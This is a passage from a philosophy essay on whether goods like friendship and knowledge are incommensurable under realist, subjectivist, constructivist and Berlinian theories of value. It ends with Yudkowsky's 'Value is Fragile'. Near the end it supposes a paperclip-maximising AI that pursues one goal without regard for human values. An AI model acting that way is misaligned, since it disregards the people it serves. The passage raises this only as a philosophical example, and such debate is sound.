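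Expressivists do have trouble explaining the argument's logic. If "a friendless world is worth next to nothing" is neither true nor false, it is unclear how it could follow from anything. *Moral Anti-Realism* treats this as a serious difficulty, since people use moral sentences as premises and in "if" clauses, just as they use "the cat is brown". But the problem affects all reasoning about value, so it gives no special reason to doubt line 4.

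Error theory is an exception to line 5. According to error theory, nothing has value, so there are no basic values and line 1 is false. A future is then worth nothing with or without friendship, so losing friendship makes no difference. Line 5 can be true only of theories on which some things are better than others.

On those theories, people can state lines 1 to 4 and draw the same inferences from them. But the lines may be better supported on some theories than on others, because what makes a claim about value true also affects what counts as evidence for it.

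### Goods that nobody has recognised

If value doesn't depend on us, there may be goods we have not noticed. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* (Kirwin 2023) compares seeing value to seeing what is in a professor's study. The janitor notices a banana skin in the wastepaper basket, while a visiting botanist notices a rare orchid on the windowsill. Both are really there, but what people see depends on what they know. Kirwin used to find Mark Rothko's paintings boring. When she came to like them, it seemed to her that they had always had a depth she had been unable to see.

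Unrecognised goods could compensate for a loss. Suppose that a third good, which nobody has thought of yet, counts as much per unit as friendship and knowledge, and that the values of the three add up. A world with 10 units each of friendship and knowledge and none of the new good is worth 20. If it loses its friendship and gains 15 units of the new good, it is worth 25. But if friendship is essential, the new good can't compensate for its loss, however valuable the new good is.

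Line 4 is about a future that lacks one good "however much it has of the rest". Realists hold that value is objective, so we could all be wrong about it, and the rest may include goods that nobody has imagined. That makes line 4 harder to establish. But on the same view, friendship could matter in ways we have missed, which would make losing it worse than we think.

Subjectivists can allow for new goods as well. In his last essay, part of which appears online as *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (1998), Berlin suggests that the early Romantics created some of the values we now accept. Before the eighteenth century, he says, nobody thought it was good for a society to contain many opinions, and nobody admired a person for sincerely believing something false. A realist would say that the Romantics discovered these values. Either way, people came to recognise goods that earlier generations would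 not have counted as goods, and later generations could do the same.

### Whose attitudes count

Subjectivists have to say whose attitudes make things good. Suppose that people today give friendship a weight of 0.9 and knowledge a weight of 0.1. They leave a world at (0, 40), where later generations have grown up without friends and have the opposite weights. If a world's value is the weighted average of its friendship and knowledge, (10, 10) is worth 10 to everyone. But (0, 40) is worth only 4 by the standards of people today, and 36 by the standards of those who live in it.

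The gain in knowledge has not made up for the loss if only present attitudes count, but it has done so several times over if only the later generations' attitudes count. If both count and nothing settles how to combine them, the two worlds may be incommensurable. Realists don't have to choose whose attitudes count, because they can say that the later generations are missing something good whether or not they want it.

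Even one person's attitudes may not settle whether two worlds are incommensurable. She may have no preference between (10, 10) and (5, 25), and still have none if someone adds a unit of knowledge to (5, 25). A realist can suspect that one world is better and that she can't tell which. If value depends only on her preferences, there is nothing more to find out, and the worlds are incommensurable because her preferences don't rank them. If she later makes up her mind, they will no longer be incommensurable, although neither world has changed.

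Most subjectivists don't count every desire, because people want things that are bad for them or that they misunderstand. Griffin counted only informed desires, but he worried that once we ask what informed people would want, the features of the things they want seem to explain most of their value, and it matters less that anyone wants them. A subjectivist who says that friendship is good because anyone who understood it would want it is quite close to realism.

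Constructivists have a similar problem when a person's values conflict. Greif gives the example of Joe, who values both his long-term health and smoking. If Joe starts from health, he should conclude that he has reason to give up smoking, but if he starts from smoking, he should conclude that he has reason to give up on his health. Street thinks he should start from whichever value he holds more strongly, because it is more truly his own. Greif objects that someone who starts from the weaker value is still valuing something, even if badly, so Street can't derive her rule from what it is to value things.

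The same could happen to someone who believes both that nothing makes up for losing all one's friends and that a vast enough increase in knowledge would make the world better. If nothing determines which belief she should start from, there may be no answer to whether (0, 1,000,000) is better for her than (10, 10).

Greif also argues that constructivists can't evaluate a person's distant past and future selves. If he is right, one might doubt whether they can evaluate distant futures such as those in line 4. They could answer that people choosing between two futures can judge both by the values they hold now. But this would give present attitudes priority, which is one of the answers that subjectivists have to defend.

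Realists can still accept incommensurability. Vasile (2010), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Indeterminacy*, argues that they can readily accept that some moral questions have no determinate answer. She also discusses the suggestion that constructivists can better explain why fully informed people would go on disagreeing about such questions. If realism is true, the lack of an answer is itself a fact that fully informed people should know, so we would expect them to stop arguing. Constructivists hold that the truth depends on what these people conclude, so there is no such fact for them to know beforehand.

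### Incommensurable for some people

Joseph Raz holds that friendship and money can be incommensurable for people who take part in the practice of friendship and comparable for everyone else. Chang explains that, for Raz, what friendship requires depends on "social forms", which include shared beliefs, folklore and high culture. Raz recognises no neutral standpoint from which one group is right and the other wrong.

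Chang objects that this leaves only a "mere shadow" of incomparability as philosophers usually understand it. She adds that if truths about value can be relative in this way, "friendship is better than money" could be one of them. Raz had rejected that ranking because he thought it condemned people who choose money, but if it held only for people who take part in friendship, it would imply nothing about anyone else.

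The relativity also makes Raz's view a poor basis for line 4. In a world where the practice of friendship has died out, friendship and money are no longer incommensurable for anyone. People today can still judge that world from within their own practice, but they can't say that its inhabitants are making a mistake.

Chang does not object that Raz makes value subjective. *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes relativism, on which moral claims are true only relative to a person or group, from the view that moral facts depend on our minds. For example, someone could be both a relativist and a realist by believing that people of different castes have different duties and that this is simply how the universe is. Raz's view could likewise be true even if some values don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

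Elizabeth Anderson's argument relies more directly on a theory of what value is. She argues that two paintings are incommensurable because ranking them is pointless, and that inference requires her pragmatism. A realist can agree that the comparison is pointless and still think it has an answer, just as the number of grains of sand on a beach is either odd or even, though it is pointless to ask which.

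On fitting-attitude accounts such as Wlodek Rabinowicz's, two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either. These accounts leave open what makes a preference permissible. A realist might say that objective limits keep the weight on friendship between 1/3 and 2/3. A subjectivist who accepts whatever anyone prefers might have to allow every weight from 0 to 1. The friendless world (0, 20) would then be worthless at a weight of 1 and twice as good as (10, 10) at a weight of 0.

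A more permissive theory therefore makes line 2 easier to defend but line 4 harder, because line 4 requires every permissible ranking to agree. Defending line 4 takes a theory that rules out a great many preferences. Realism or Kantian constructivism seems better suited to this than a subjectivism that accepts whatever people want.

### Berlin's human horizon

Isaiah Berlin thought that values were both plural and objective. In the same late essay, he denies that the choice between kindness and concentration camps is a matter of taste, like taking milk in one's coffee. He thought that the number of values people can pursue while remaining recognisably human is limited, perhaps to 26, 74 or 122. Someone who does not pursue one of these values can still understand why another person does, and imagine how they might have done the same in that person's place. Writers on Berlin call this shared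 range of intelligible values the human horizon.

Berlin calls these values objective because pursuing them is part of being human, and it is an objective fact that we are human. But this is not realism as defined above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin notes that he also described values as human creations, and it distinguishes two things he might have meant by "objective". He might have meant that people in fact value liberty and would be miserable without it, or that human nature makes liberty good for them.

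These readings lead to different answers about a society whose members have stopped caring about liberty and are content. If liberty is a value only because people want it and suffer without it, this society may have lost nothing that matters to it. But if liberty is good for people because of their nature, the society's members are worse off in one respect, even if they never notice. We can't learn from either reading how much worse the society is overall, or what liberty would be worth to beings with a different nature.

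We also can't use the human horizon to tell which societies are good. Berlin thought he could understand how people with enough false beliefs might become Nazis, but he still thought others had to fight them. So we can't show that a friendless society of scholars would be good just by showing that its way of life is intelligible. But we can say that its members would be pursuing a recognisable human value, unlike a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

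### What intuitions are evidence of

Much of the case for and against line 4 rests on intuitions about trade-offs, such as the feeling that no amount of muzak is as good as a century of ecstasy. How strongly such feelings count as evidence depends partly on what value is. For example, John Stuart Mill's test for whether one pleasure is higher than another relies on the preferences of people who have experienced both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two readings of the test. These judges' preferences might help us *discover* which pleasure is better, as a thermometer helps us discover the temperature, or they might *make* it better. The judges could all be wrong on the first reading but not on the second.

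For realists, intuitions are at best evidence about value, as thermometer readings are evidence about temperature. They can be wrong even when many people share them. *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a fast ball leaving a curved tube. The ball goes straight, but many people believe it will keep curving, and physicists don't count that intuition as evidence against Newton's theory. Street and others argue that evolution may have misled us about value too. Our ancestors survived by cooperating, so we would probably feel that nothing makes up for losing our friends whether or not that was true.

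A realist can reply that evolution also gave us fairly reliable eyesight. But seeing where a tiger is has obvious advantages, and it is harder to explain why natural selection would have favoured correct opinions about whether a million units of knowledge outweigh every friendship on Earth. If this doubt weakens the intuition that a friendless world would be dreadful, it also weakens the intuition that enough knowledge would make up for the loss, so it doesn't favour either side.

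Subjectivists can worry less about evolution. If friendship is good because people want it, it doesn't matter that natural selection made them want it. Their problem is that people misjudge what they want. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people who say they would never trade a value often change their minds after thinking of counterexamples. Someone who can't picture a million units of knowledge may also be wrong about what she would prefer if she could. The intuition is then good evidence of what she wants now, but weak evidence of what she would want if she were informed.

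For expressivists, a person's intuition about (0, 1,000,000) is an attitude towards it, and there is no further fact that the intuition could get right or wrong. Expressivists can still ask whether she would keep that attitude if she knew more, or whether it fits her other attitudes.

The proofs about superior goods also have different consequences on different theories of value. They show that several plausible beliefs about value can't all be true, so a realist has to conclude that at least one is false. A subjectivist can also check whether people's preferences are complete and transitive, as the proofs assume. If preferences aren't, value may not be either.

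### Yudkowsky's standard of improvement

In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that changing human morals for the better requires a standard of improvement, and that this standard exists "in our brains, and our brains alone". He might seem to mean that value depends on human attitudes. If so, his conclusion would be false under realism.

But where people store a standard is a different question from what makes it correct. For a time, perhaps only the Pythagoreans knew their result about the diagonal of a square. If they had all died, the knowledge would have been lost, but the result would still have been true. A realist can also agree that knowledge of what is good now exists only in human brains, and fear that a future shaped by other minds would contain little that is good.

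Yudkowsky uses the claim about brains to answer people who expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to recognise what is worthwhile. He argues that a machine built to maximise paperclips would choose whatever produced the most paperclips, and that it would not develop human values on its own that would correct this. His argument conflicts with the kind of realism on which every intelligent mind would discover the truth about value and act on it. Other realists can accept the argument, because a mind could fail to discover the truth about value, or discover it and not care.

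The claim helps explain how a future might come to lack a good, but not how bad that would be. The same is true of his argument that an intelligent being need not get bored.

His reply to people who would welcome a future full of alien goals has the same limitation. He points out that their openness to strange minds is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser would not share. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks they can judge the future without using any values. But a person who loves variety and a person who would gladly repeat one perfect experience forever are both judging by standards in their own brains. If they disagree about whether a future without variety is nearly worthless, we can't settle the matter by pointing out that both standards are human.
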